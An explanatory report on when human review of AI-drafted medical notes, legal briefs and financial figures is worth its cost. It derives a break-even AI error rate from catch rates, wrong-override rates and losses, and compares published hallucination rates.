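# The net value of human review as AI error rates fall

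## What it means to review an AI's work

In human review of AI output, a qualified person reads what an AI system has produced and decides whether to accept, change or reject it before it reaches the patient, court or client. Reviewers can stop some of the AI's mistakes, but they miss others and occasionally make mistaken changes to passages that were right. They also spend paid hours reading whether or not there are errors to find. Review can therefore do more harm than good, depending partly on how often the AI errs.

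The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them (Toro-Tobon, 2026, *Clinician in the loop*). The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) goes further and asks that a licensed physician review every AI output before it affects care and keep final authority over it. But it also accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently under human accountability.

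By August 2026 this had become an open dispute. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". The same week, Zeke Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argued in JAMA, a medical journal, that physicians who correct an AI that is better than they are will probably make its work worse (*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*).

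### Three drafts on their way to use

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary, an account of the stay for whoever looks after the patient next. April Liang, a hospital physician at Stanford, estimates that this takes 15 to 30 minutes per patient. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes an AI tool that began drafting these summaries on a 24-bed unit in 2025. Every morning, the unit's 11 physicians received a secure email with a draft for each of their patients. Each draft had a line on why the patient came in, an overview of the admission, and a structured summary for each diagnosis. The physicians could ignore the draft, or revise it and use it.

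The "brief hospital course" is the part of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) describes one way to draft it by giving a large language model (an AI that generates text) all the notes in the patient's electronic record from before the discharge. Suppose the draft lists a blood thinner among the current medicines, but the surgeon stopped that drug on the third day. If the reviewing doctor remembers this or opens the surgeon's note, they delete the line. Otherwise they sign the summary with the error in it, and the family physician renews the drug.

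In law, the usual example is the brief, a written argument to a court that relies on earlier decisions. An AI can draft one in minutes, with citations, but the lawyer then has to confirm that each cited case exists and read enough of it to see whether it supports the draft's claim. The American Bar Association treats this as part of a lawyer's duty to the court. Its guidance, according to the law firm White & Case (2026), requires lawyers to check the citations and correct errors of fact and law before filing. In the best-known failure, a federal judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 over a brief with fictitious cases that ChatGPT had produced. *Paste in Haste* (Andreoni, 2026) recounts that the lawyers had failed to verify them. An invented case is a *fabrication*, meaning content the AI made up. A brief can also contain an *error of omission*, such as leaving out the decision that controls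 the outcome, which a lawyer won't find by looking up only the cases the draft cites.

Finance offers a simpler example of the same job. Summarising documents and extracting information from them is the most common use of generative AI among US brokerage firms, according to *GenAI*, a guidance page from FINRA, the body that oversees those firms. The page lists human review of the outputs among the practices firms may want to consider. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a brief with nine figures, the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, taken from the quarterly reports they file with the US securities regulator. In the paper's experiment an AI model does the checking, but an analyst would work in much the same way, opening each filing and comparing the number there with the number in the brief. Some mistakes look plausible because a quarterly report prints the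 three-month figures beside those for the year to date, and a draft can take a real number for the right company from the wrong column. Operating margin may not appear in the filing at all, in which case the analyst has to divide operating income by revenue to check it.

### The four possible outcomes

In all of these cases the AI's output is either right or wrong, and the reviewer improves it, leaves it alone or makes it worse. That gives four outcomes worth counting.

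| Outcome | AI's output | What the reviewer does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error caught | Wrong | Notices the error and puts it right | The lawyer finds that a cited case does not exist and replaces it with a real one |
| Error escaped | Wrong | Accepts the output, or changes it without putting it right | The doctor signs a summary that still lists the stopped drug |
| Correct output accepted | Correct | Leaves it as it is, or rewords it harmlessly | The analyst compares the revenue figure with the filing and moves on |
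| Correct output wrongly overridden | Correct | Replaces it with something wrong or worse | The analyst "corrects" a quarterly figure to the year-to-date one |

A reviewer who senses that something is off and then puts in a different mistake has not caught the error. It counts as escaped.

Filling in such a table requires knowing the right answer. *Actionable Feedback* compares each edit with a hospital course that a clinician wrote for the same patient. An edit counts as reasonable if it fits the rest of the summary, reads like clinical writing, adds only details that the clinician's version supports, and removes only details that conflict with that version. In everyday practice, reviewers have no such reference. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who looks at a thyroid nodule on ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. The doctor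 has to decide whether to override the flag without knowing if that would correct an error or reject a correct output.

### The rates and the costs

Six quantities describe how a review performs. The example values below are for 1,000 figures in AI-drafted financial briefs. The values of 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per escaped error come from *Counting the Bandages*. The rest are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not estimates.

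| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (*p*) | Share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them | 10%, or 100 wrong figures |
| Catch rate (*d*) | Share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and puts right | 60%, or 60 of the 100 |
| Wrong-override rate (*f*) | Share of correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with something wrong or worse | 2%, or 18 of the other 900 |
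| Review cost (*c*) | Time or money spent reviewing one output, whether or not it contains an error | 3 minutes, or 50 hours for all 1,000 |
| Loss per escaped error (*L*) | What a wrong output costs if it passes review and someone uses it, less the cost of repairing it had the reviewer caught it | 10 hours |
| Loss per wrong override (*M*) | What it costs to replace a correct output with a worse one | 10 hours |

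The review reduces the number of wrong figures that go out from 100 to 58, of which the reviewer missed 40 and introduced 18. If the AI error rate falls and nothing else changes, there are fewer errors to catch, but the reading takes just as long. The *break-even error rate*, *p\**, is the rate at which the expected gains from review equal the expected losses and cost.

An AI error rate needs a unit, such as a figure or a whole brief. If 1% of an AI's figures are wrong and the errors fall independently, about 9% of briefs with nine figures contain at least one error. A vendor could therefore quote the lower rate and a critic the higher one for the same AI.

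The catch rate and the wrong-override rate only make sense as a pair. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes about its own mathematical model that, with no limit or penalty on false alarms, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. A lawyer who struck every citation from every brief would remove all the fabricated ones, but would also lose cases for lack of real ones. The two rates also apply to groups of very different size. In the example, the 60% catch rate applies to 100 wrong figures and the 2% wrong-override rate applies to 900 correct ones, so the 2% matters more than its size suggests.

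Reviewers spend effort on every output, good or bad, because they don't know in advance which is which. In medicine they also have a legal and ethical reason, which *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) calls an "accountability paradox": physicians cannot delegate their clinical responsibility, so they must verify the whole draft even when it is accurate. A firm deciding whether to buy an AI tool has to compare the cost of checking a draft with the cost of producing the work unaided. *The Checking Problem* (2026) rests the economic case for such tools in regulated firms on that ratio. But once a draft exists, the firm only has to decide whether to review it.

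The losses are the hardest quantities to estimate. For a lawyer, an escaped error can bring a court penalty as well as harm to the client. The National Law Review reports that Florida's Supreme Court has adopted a statewide rule that lets courts impose sanctions when a filing is inconsistent with what its signer certified. In the thyroid case, if the AI's flag is wrong and the doctor accepts it, the patient may go through unnecessary and possibly harmful care, which is the loss per escaped error. If the flag is right and the doctor overrides it, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and the doctor may be liable, which is the loss per wrong override. Even a correct override takes work, since the doctor has to document it, justify skipping the biopsy and reassure the patient. That work is a repair cost, which is why the definition of *L* includes a subtraction.

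### Second opinions, advice and audits

People use "human in the loop" for several arrangements that work differently from review.

A *second opinion*, in the sense that matters here, is one that the professional forms before seeing the AI's answer. A radiologist reads the scan, writes down a finding, and only then compares it with the machine's. The AI cannot have swayed a judgement that was already on paper. The price is a full reading of every scan, plus some way to settle the disagreements. A reviewer starts from the AI's answer, which is quicker, but the resulting judgement is not independent. (The phrase has another use too. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said in September 2026 that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", as reported by Landi (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*. There the AI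 supplies the opinion and nobody need review it.)

*Advice* is something a professional may consult before making their own decision. Medical record systems have warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations for decades, and Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that doctors weigh these warnings with everything else they know about the patient and then decide. Review differs in practice because a reviewer who approves a draft without checking it accepts the AI's decision, while a doctor who ignores advice still relies on their own. Stanford's morning emails were a borderline case, since nobody had to open them, but a physician who based the summary on the draft had become its reviewer.

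An *audit* examines outputs after people have used them, and usually only a sample. It finds errors too late to stop people from using those outputs, but it can estimate the AI error rate and give grounds for repairing the system or switching it off. Utah's experiments with AI that renews existing prescriptions include both review and audit. In the first phase of the state's agreement with the company Doctronic, a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). This is review in the full sense, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that it was still in force seven months after the launch, with later phases due to check only samples.

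The state's agreement with a second company, Legion, which covers psychiatric medicines, defines the change from one to the other more exactly. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, a physician must review the first 250 requests before the prescription is sent and must agree with the AI in more than 98% of them, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 retrospectively and must agree with the AI in more than 99%. After that, the scheme relies on random monthly samples. Both thresholds measure agreement, so a case in which the AI and the physician make the same mistake counts as a success.

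Audits can also be used alongside review. The American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* calls for both when health insurers use AI to decide on coverage, with new audits after any significant change to the model. *Selective review* falls between full review and audit. A professional checks some outputs before use and lets the others through, choosing which to check by the AI's confidence, by the stakes or at random.

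### Why the more accurate party does not settle the matter

Much of the public argument is about whether AI is now better than doctors, which is a different question from whether a doctor's review improves the AI's work. To show the difference, Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical example in which an AI detects 95% of the nodules on chest scans and radiologists detect 90%. Langlotz argues that it would be a mistake to conclude that the AI should replace the radiologists, because a radiologist will find some of the 5% that the AI missed.

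This is correct, but it counts only the gains from review. Say the AI marks 950 of 1,000 nodules and misses 50. If the radiologist's misses are unrelated to the AI's, the radiologist will find 90% of those 50, or 45. If the radiologist also wrongly dismisses 2% of the nodules the AI marked, that loses 19. Together they find 976, compared with 950 for the AI alone. But if the AI and the radiologist tend to miss the same faint nodules, the radiologist might find only 10 of the 50. With the same 19 dismissals, they find 941 together, which is fewer than the AI finds alone.

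Between the two versions, the *error overlap* changed, while the accuracy of the AI and of the reviewer stayed the same. Error overlap is how much more or less often the two go wrong on the same cases than chance would produce. Low overlap shows only what a radiologist could find by reading the scan afresh. A radiologist who glances at the AI's marks and then signs off may find none of the 50, however good they are alone.

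## The formula for a review's net value

The six quantities defined above combine into a formula for the net value of reviewing one output, compared with using that output unreviewed:

*V* = *p·d·L* − (1 − *p*)·*f·M* − *c*

The first term is the expected gain. The AI's output is wrong with probability *p*, and the reviewer then corrects it with probability *d*, which saves *L*. The second term is the expected damage. The output is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and the reviewer then makes it worse with probability *f*, which causes a loss of *M*. The review cost *c* isn't multiplied by a probability because the reviewer reads every output. Errors that escape review don't appear in the formula because they would have done the same harm without it.

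Setting *V* to zero and solving for *p* gives the break-even error rate:

*p\** = (*c* + *f·M*) / (*d·L* + *f·M*)

The numerator is the average loss from reviewing a correct output. The denominator is how much more a review is worth when the output is wrong than when it is right. On average, the firm does better with review if the AI's error rate is above *p\**, and without it if the rate is below.

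Doctors face the same calculation when they decide whether to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes a method introduced by Pauker and Kassirer, in which the *test threshold* is the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between testing a patient and ruling the disease out. Its formula in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* matches *p\** term for term. In the medical version, *d* is the share of sick patients the test detects, *f* is its false-positive rate, *L* is the benefit of treating a sick patient, *M* is the harm of treating a healthy one, and *c* is the cost and harm of the test itself. There is also an upper threshold, above which the doctor treats without testing. For an AI draft, this would be the probability of error above which it is better to write the draft again than to look for errors.

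### A worked example

Suppose an AI drafts contract clauses and a lawyer checks them. Using invented amounts, an error that gets through costs $10,000, a wrong override of a correct clause costs $500, and a lawyer's check costs $100. The lawyer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 3% of the correct clauses.

If the AI gets 10% of its clauses wrong, 1,000 clauses contain 100 errors. The lawyer catches 60 of them and saves $600,000. The lawyer also spoils 27 of the 900 correct clauses, which costs $13,500, and reading the clauses costs $100,000. The net gain is $486,500, or $486.50 per clause.

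Since *f·M* is 0.03 × 500 = 15 and *d·L* is 0.6 × 10,000 = 6,000, the break-even rate *p\** is 115 / 6,015, or about 1.9%.

| Change to the example | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9% |
| Loss per escaped error (*L*) falls from 10,000 to 1,000 | 18.7% |
| Catch rate (*d*) halves to 30% | 3.8% |
| Review cost (*c*) doubles to 200 | 3.6% |
| Wrong-override rate (*f*) doubles to 6% | 2.2% |
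| Loss per wrong override (*M*) rises from 500 to 10,000 | 6.3% |

The cost of an escaped error has by far the largest effect on a review's net value. If the AI errs on 5% of clauses, review gains about $186 per clause when an escaped error costs $10,000, but loses about $84 per clause when it costs $1,000. A firm with the same AI and the same lawyer for both kinds of clause should therefore review only the first. Wrong overrides hardly matter in the original example because they cost little. If spoiling a correct clause cost as much as missing an error, wrong overrides would more than triple the break-even rate.

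If *d* and *f* stay fixed, the value of review falls linearly with the AI's error rate. In the original example, each percentage-point drop in the error rate reduces the value of a review by about $60.

| AI error rate | Net value of reviewing one clause |
|---|---|
| 10% | +$486.50 |
| 5% | +$185.75 |
| 2% | +$5.30 |
| 1% | −$54.85 |
| 0.1% | −$108.99 |
| 0% | −$115.00 |

The line ends at −(*c* + *f·M*), where the AI makes no errors. The lawyer still spends $100 of time on each clause and does $15 of damage on average, for a total loss of $115. That is the most a needless review can lose on average, whereas skipping the review of an AI that errs 10% of the time gives up $486.50. A firm unsure which of these two AIs it has bought should therefore lean towards checking.

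### When only accuracy counts

Many arguments about review consider only accuracy, which amounts to setting the review cost to zero and treating both kinds of loss as equal. Review then helps only if *p·d* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*f*, that is, if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil. Meehl and Rosen (1955) made the same point about psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They held that a test is worth using only if it produces more correct decisions than going by how common each condition is.

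Consider a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs.

| AI error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Correct outputs spoilt per 1,000 | Change in accuracy | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 40 | +12 points | 80% |
| 5% | 40 | 47.5 | −0.75 points | 46% |
| 1% | 8 | 49.5 | −4.15 points | 14% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. At an AI error rate of 20%, four out of five of their overrides are right, and at 1% about six out of seven are wrong. The break-even rate is *f* / (*d* + *f*), here about 5.9%, and at that point exactly half the overrides are right. (The last column leaves out harmless rewording and cases where the reviewer swaps one mistake for another.)

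A reviewer can be worth having even if most of their overrides are wrong. Ignoring the cost of reading, overrides save money on average if the share that are right exceeds *M* / (*L* + *M*), which is only 4.8% for the contract losses of $10,000 and $500. In the last row of the table, accuracy drops by more than four points, but the reviewer prevents $80 of losses per clause and causes about $25. This review would look harmful in an experiment that measured only accuracy. It does lose money at $100 per check, but only because the lawyer's time costs more than the roughly $55 the review saves.

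Some models of review leave out wrong overrides, so they cannot show review lowering accuracy. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives accuracy after review as 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the AI's error rate and *q* is the chance that the reviewer corrects an error. This is never lower than the AI's own accuracy, 1 − *p*. The simplification suits the paper's question, which is how to pay people to make an effort, but it rules out the loss of accuracy that matters here.

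A firm can also apply the condition without measuring *d* and *f* separately. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) instead uses the share of fields that are still wrong after review. In this report's terms, review has positive net value if the AI error rate exceeds that remaining error rate by more than *c/L*. An auditor can estimate both error rates by checking samples from before and after review. But the remaining error rate changes as the AI improves, so a firm has to keep measuring it. With the reviewer in the table, 8% of outputs are still wrong after review when the AI errs 20% of the time. A firm that treated 8% as fixed would stop reviewing once the AI's error rate fell to 8%, even if reviews were free, although review would still add 1.8 points of accuracy.

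### Judging an output and looking it up

The wrong-override rate, *f*, depends heavily on what the reviewer does. A doctor deciding whether a thyroid nodule looks suspicious relies on judgement and can wrongly override a correct output. A lawyer checking whether a cited case exists can look it up, and so will seldom remove a real case. When *f* is close to zero, the break-even error rate falls to about *c* / (*d·L*).

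The difference can be large. In the earlier example of figures in financial briefs, where the analyst spoiled 2% of the correct ones, the break-even rate is 4.0%. If the analyst never spoiled a correct figure, it would be 0.8%. Checking the figures of an AI that gets 2% of them wrong would therefore be worthwhile if the analyst spoiled none, but the analyst in the example would lose the firm more than they saved. With no spoiled figures, cutting the lookup from three minutes to one, perhaps by linking each figure to its page in the filing, would lower the break-even rate to about 0.3%.

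Checking against records still takes some judgement, since the analyst may read the wrong column. Looking up citations cannot reveal a missing case, so the catch rate of a lookup depends on which errors *p* includes. For a legal brief, it makes sense to work out two break-even rates, one for looking up the citations and one for second-guessing the argument. As the AI improves, the second-guessing will usually stop being worthwhile before the lookup does.

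### Deming's rule for factories

Manufacturers worked on this problem long before anyone reviewed AI drafts. In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming (1989) gives a rule for when a factory should test the parts it buys. Testing one part costs *k1*. If a bad part gets into a product, taking the product apart, repairing it and testing it again costs *k2*. The factory should test every part if the share of bad parts is above *k1/k2*, and none if it is below.

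This is the break-even error rate for a perfect inspector, with *d* = 1 and *f* = 0. The factory must replace a bad part whether it finds it early or late, so the replacement cost cancels out. The definition of *L* subtracts the cost of repair for the same reason. Testing only some parts makes no sense under Deming's conditions, because every part is equally likely to be bad, so if testing one part is worthwhile, testing them all is too.

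One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. A bad circuit discovered at the end of the production line cost 100 times as much as a test, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. The tests found one or two bad circuits in 10,000. Deming calculated that the company was wasting 29.6 cents per circuit, or almost 10% of the manufacturing cost of a set with 60 circuits.

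Another example, from a bank, is closer to professional review. Checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, so the break-even rate was one error in 2,000 transactions. Staff made one error per 1,000, so Deming recommended checking every transaction. Deming also remarks that a checker may find only half of such errors, or at best two out of three, but leaves this out of the calculation. If checkers catch half the errors, the break-even rate rises to one in 1,000, which equals the staff's error rate, so checking gains nothing. If they catch two thirds, checking gains about 8 cents per transaction. For critical work, Deming advised having two people do the calculation separately and a machine compare the results, which is a second opinion in the sense used earlier.

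Deming's book discusses wrong rejections in the case of a factory that considers replacing a reliable test with a cheaper one. A bad part that the cheaper test passes costs *k2*, while a good part that it rejects costs only the price of the part. *M* is small in the factory because another good part can replace the rejected one. It is larger when a doctor overrules a correct diagnosis, because the patient then gets the wrong diagnosis.

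Factories come closer to this when workers try to repair what the inspector rejects. *A Study on Overestimating a Given Fraction Defective by an Imperfect Inspector* (Yang and Chang, 2014) cites an earlier proof by Yang that inspection followed by rework leaves more defective items than before if the original defect rate is low enough. It also describes an inspector of flat-screen backlights who wrongly rejected 0.86% of good units and wrongly passed 4.5% of bad ones. Suppose that one in ten reworked units (an invented figure) comes out defective, whatever its condition beforehand. The inspector and the repair line together then have a catch rate of about 86% and a wrong-override rate of 0.086%. Their break-even rate for accuracy is about 1,000 defects per million, and the industry's defect rates had already fallen to thousands or hundreds per million.

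Yang and Chang's own result is that their backlight inspector would report more defects than there are whenever the true defect rate is below about 16%. Firms that judge an AI by how often their staff change its output can overestimate its error rate in the same way. The reviewer in the accuracy table changes 5.75% of outputs when the AI errs on only 1%, so counting changes would make the AI's error rate look almost six times as high as it is.

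Deming's rule requires *statistical control*, meaning that defects vary around a stable average, so even a factory that follows "test nothing" must keep looking at samples to check that the average is still stable. Near the break-even rate, where the choice makes little difference to cost, Deming preferred to test everything because doing so provides information faster. If quality swings unpredictably, the book suggests rules by Joyce Orsini that need only the two costs. The factory tests everything if a late repair costs at least 1,000 times as much as a test, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, it tests 200 parts from each batch and tests the rest only if it finds a bad one. An AI whose vendor replaces the underlying model every few months may be closer to this unpredictable case than to a stable production line.

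Stopping inspection was also hard in practice. Emmanuel Papadakis, an engineer who supervised inspection technology, applied the rule to several manufacturing cases in 1985. Testing every item saved money where the rule called for it. The hope was to improve each process until the tests became unnecessary, but in several cases this failed and the factory had to keep testing every item indefinitely.

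### Where the assumptions fail

The straight line in the contract example depends on *d* and *f* staying the same as *p* falls. Deming noted that inspectors miss more defects when defects are rare, and if that holds for reviewers, the value of review falls faster than the line shows. Effort may also become more expensive. Yin and colleagues prove that if reviewers' pay rises in proportion to their accuracy, the pay needed to maintain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*.

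A single catch rate can also mislead when errors differ in cost. Suppose half of the AI's errors in contracts cost $100 and half cost $19,900, for an average of $10,000. A lawyer who catches 90% of the cheap errors and 30% of the expensive ones has a catch rate of 60%, as before. But the lawyer now saves an average of $3,030 per error instead of $6,000, and the break-even rate doubles to 3.8%. The formula should therefore use the share of losses that the reviewer prevents. A count of corrected mistakes will overstate that share if most were typing errors.

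The formula also treats each output as simply right or wrong, and *Counting the Bandages* similarly assumes in its model of checking that a draft has at most one defect that matters. A long document can contain several, and a reviewer who catches 60% of wrong figures will fully correct only 36% of the briefs that contain two. The usual remedy is to apply the formula to each figure or citation and add up the results. This works if the total loss is the sum of the losses from each error, but often it isn't. For example, a judge who finds ten invented cases in a brief will not necessarily impose ten times the penalty for one.

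To catch an error, a reviewer must both notice it and correct it. If a lawyer notices 60% of the errors and correctly repairs four out of five of those, *d* is 48% and the break-even rate in the contract example rises from 1.9% to 2.4%. An experiment that records only whether people spotted the error will therefore overstate the value of their review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) tests the effect of failed corrections in a simulation where AI flags errors in US food-assistance payments and people correct them. When reviewers looked only at flagged cases and corrected every real error among them, 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target. When only 60% of corrections succeeded, 17 did, and the failed corrections still used up reviewing time.

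The loss from an escaped error may be difficult to price. Deming thought the business a company loses through dissatisfied customers could be enormous and impossible to estimate. The loss also depends on the kind of error the AI made. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which models when a classifier should pass a case to a person, sets different costs for a false alarm and a miss. It also counts the reviewer's expected errors as part of the cost of review.

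When people cannot agree on what an error costs, they can calculate the break-even cost instead. *Counting the Bandages* does this for the choice between working with and without an AI tool. If the tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if each defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. In the contract lawyer's case, review is worthwhile only if an escaped error costs more than about $19,100 when the AI errs 1% of the time, or about $192,000 when it errs 0.1% of the time. A partner who cannot say what an error costs may still be able to say whether it is more than $192,000. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) solves for the cost of a review instead, and cautions that the values in its formula are meant to be varied and are not market prices.

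Rare disasters cause a worse problem, because a firm's past errors may not include one. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 escaped errors cost $1,000 each and the remaining one costs $10 million. The average is about $11,000, but a firm that examines 100 past errors has a 90% chance of finding no disaster among them. It would then put *L* at $1,000 and the break-even rate at 18.7%, when the true break-even rate is 1.7%. With an AI that errs 5% of the time, the firm would believe that each review loses $84 and stop reviewing, although each review actually gains about $216. Even with the correct average, the formula counts a thousand losses of $10,000 the same as a single loss of $10 million. A small law firm that could survive the first but not the second has good reason to keep reviewing at error rates well below *p\**.

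## What an AI error rate measures, and how low it now is

The formula needs a value for *p*, but some published error rates are per item and others are per document, and the two are not interchangeable. The gap between them grows with the length of the document. If errors are independent, the same 1% error rate per item that led to errors in about 9% of the briefs with nine figures would lead to at least one bad citation in about 33% of legal briefs with 40 citations (1 − 0.99^40). To reduce that share to 1%, the AI could get only about one citation in 4,000 wrong.

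The right unit for an error rate depends on what the reviewer is deciding. A lawyer who looks up citations one at a time needs the rate per citation. A partner deciding whether to read the brief needs the rate per brief, and must also state the review cost and the losses per brief.

### Claims, responses and refusals

Errors often cluster, so this arithmetic gives only a rough conversion between units. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows GPT-5 Thinking's error rate in August 2025 as 4.5% of claims, with about 7.5 claims per response. If those errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. The chart shows a major error in only 4.8% of responses, partly because that figure excludes minor errors and perhaps also because errors cluster.

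When OpenAI tested the same model again for a comparison with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it found errors in 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses, according to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows*. The claim rate was a quarter of its earlier value, while the response rate was one and a half times its earlier value. A buyer would learn nothing about the model by comparing a claim rate from one test with a response rate from the other. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* also cautions that other AI models detected the errors and may have made mistakes themselves.

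Refusals can also lower a measured error rate. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often five models invent software packages when they write code. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of the five per package named (5.02%) but the lowest per response (2.15%), mainly because it refuses 31.5% of the prompts. Its rate is about 3.1% among the responses that aren't refusals. A refusal isn't a wrong output, but someone then has to do the work by hand, so a firm should count that labor as a cost of the tool.

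### Trivial errors and serious ones

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked 450 notes that a language model had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% contained a *hallucination*, here meaning something the transcript did not support. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 3.45% contained relevant information that the notes left out.

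The notes averaged about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions each, so omissions were about nine times as common. Comparing the two percentages gives a ratio of only a little over two because their denominators differ. The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Only 17% of the omissions were major, compared with 44% of the hallucinations, but there were still more than three major omissions for every major hallucination. A doctor who checks only what is in the note will therefore miss most of the major errors.

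A single rate can also give equal weight to errors with very different consequences. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, an AI tool that watches and listens to a consultation got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, or 2%. Nine of the 46 were wrong dates of birth. In another, the tool recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

Even when researchers agree on the unit, they have to decide what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial *AI scribes*, which draft a note from a recording or transcript of a consultation. AI models proposed errors in 565 notes, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. By this standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. But when the researchers changed the same model's instruction from strict to lenient, the share of proposed errors it confirmed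 rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. In a sample of the notes, the share containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

The strict figure is probably too low. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12, but both also judged every rejected candidate they saw to be a real error. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in standards could explain much of that range.

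### Rates for particular tasks

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 responses from an AI that advised clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The physicians found hallucinations in 3.4% of the responses but potentially harmful advice in 7.8%, including 2.5% with a major safety concern. The 7.8% is the more relevant error rate for a reviewer deciding whether to follow the advice. In 37% of cases, there were safety concerns about the notes clinicians had written before consulting the AI.

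*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 in dermatology on multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and on open questions based on case reports from 2025 or later. The table gives both results alongside those for other tasks.

| Task | AI and date | Share wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in primary care notes | Language model with 18 set-ups, published 2025 | 1.47% hallucinated | Asgari and colleagues |
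| Whole notes by AI scribes | Three products, June and August 2026 | 31.3% with a confirmed error | Fox and colleagues |
| Advice to clinicians in Kenya | GPT-4o, July to September 2024 | 7.8% potentially harmful | Agweyu and colleagues |
| Dermatology questions | GPT-5, published 2026 | 7.3% of multiple-choice, 22.9% of open questions | Chanda and colleagues |
| Answers to ChatGPT-style prompts | GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 0.8% of claims; 5.8% of responses with a major error | Aigazine |
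| Software packages named in code | Five models, published 2026 | 3.6% to 5.0% | *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* |
| Briefs with nine company figures | Claude Haiku 5.5, October 2026 | None of 140 | *Counting the Bandages* |

Several of these models are already old. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an idea of how quickly models are improving on one set of questions about stroke care. In October 2025, GPT-5 produced two hallucinations and one critical mistake, and OpenAI's o3 produced nine hallucinations. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 produced no hallucinations or critical mistakes.

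Developers often announce such progress as a percentage reduction. According to DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. A firm cannot use that figure in the formula without knowing GPT-5.3 Instant's rate of hallucinated claims.

### How averages mislead

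OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports that GPT-5 Thinking got about 1% or less of its claims wrong on three public tests, compared with 4.5% on real ChatGPT traffic. The scribes show a similar gap, with confirmed errors in 43.4% of notes on recorded British consultations, in which real clinicians saw actors playing patients, and in 13.5% to 18.3% of notes on scenarios the researchers had written. A hospital that tested a scribe on its own made-up cases could badly underestimate the error rate.

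An AI's weaknesses can be specific to a setting or a type of case. In Kenya, the AI read "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. In dermatology, the models tended to do worse on rarer categories of disease.

A firm's average error rate can be below its break-even rate while some of its work is still worth reviewing. Suppose the AI in the contract example drafts 900 routine clauses with an error rate of 0.5% and 100 unusual ones with an error rate of 10%. The average is 1.45%, below the break-even rate of 1.9%, so the firm stops reviewing. But reviewing only the unusual clauses would have gained it $48,650.

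### Which errors remain

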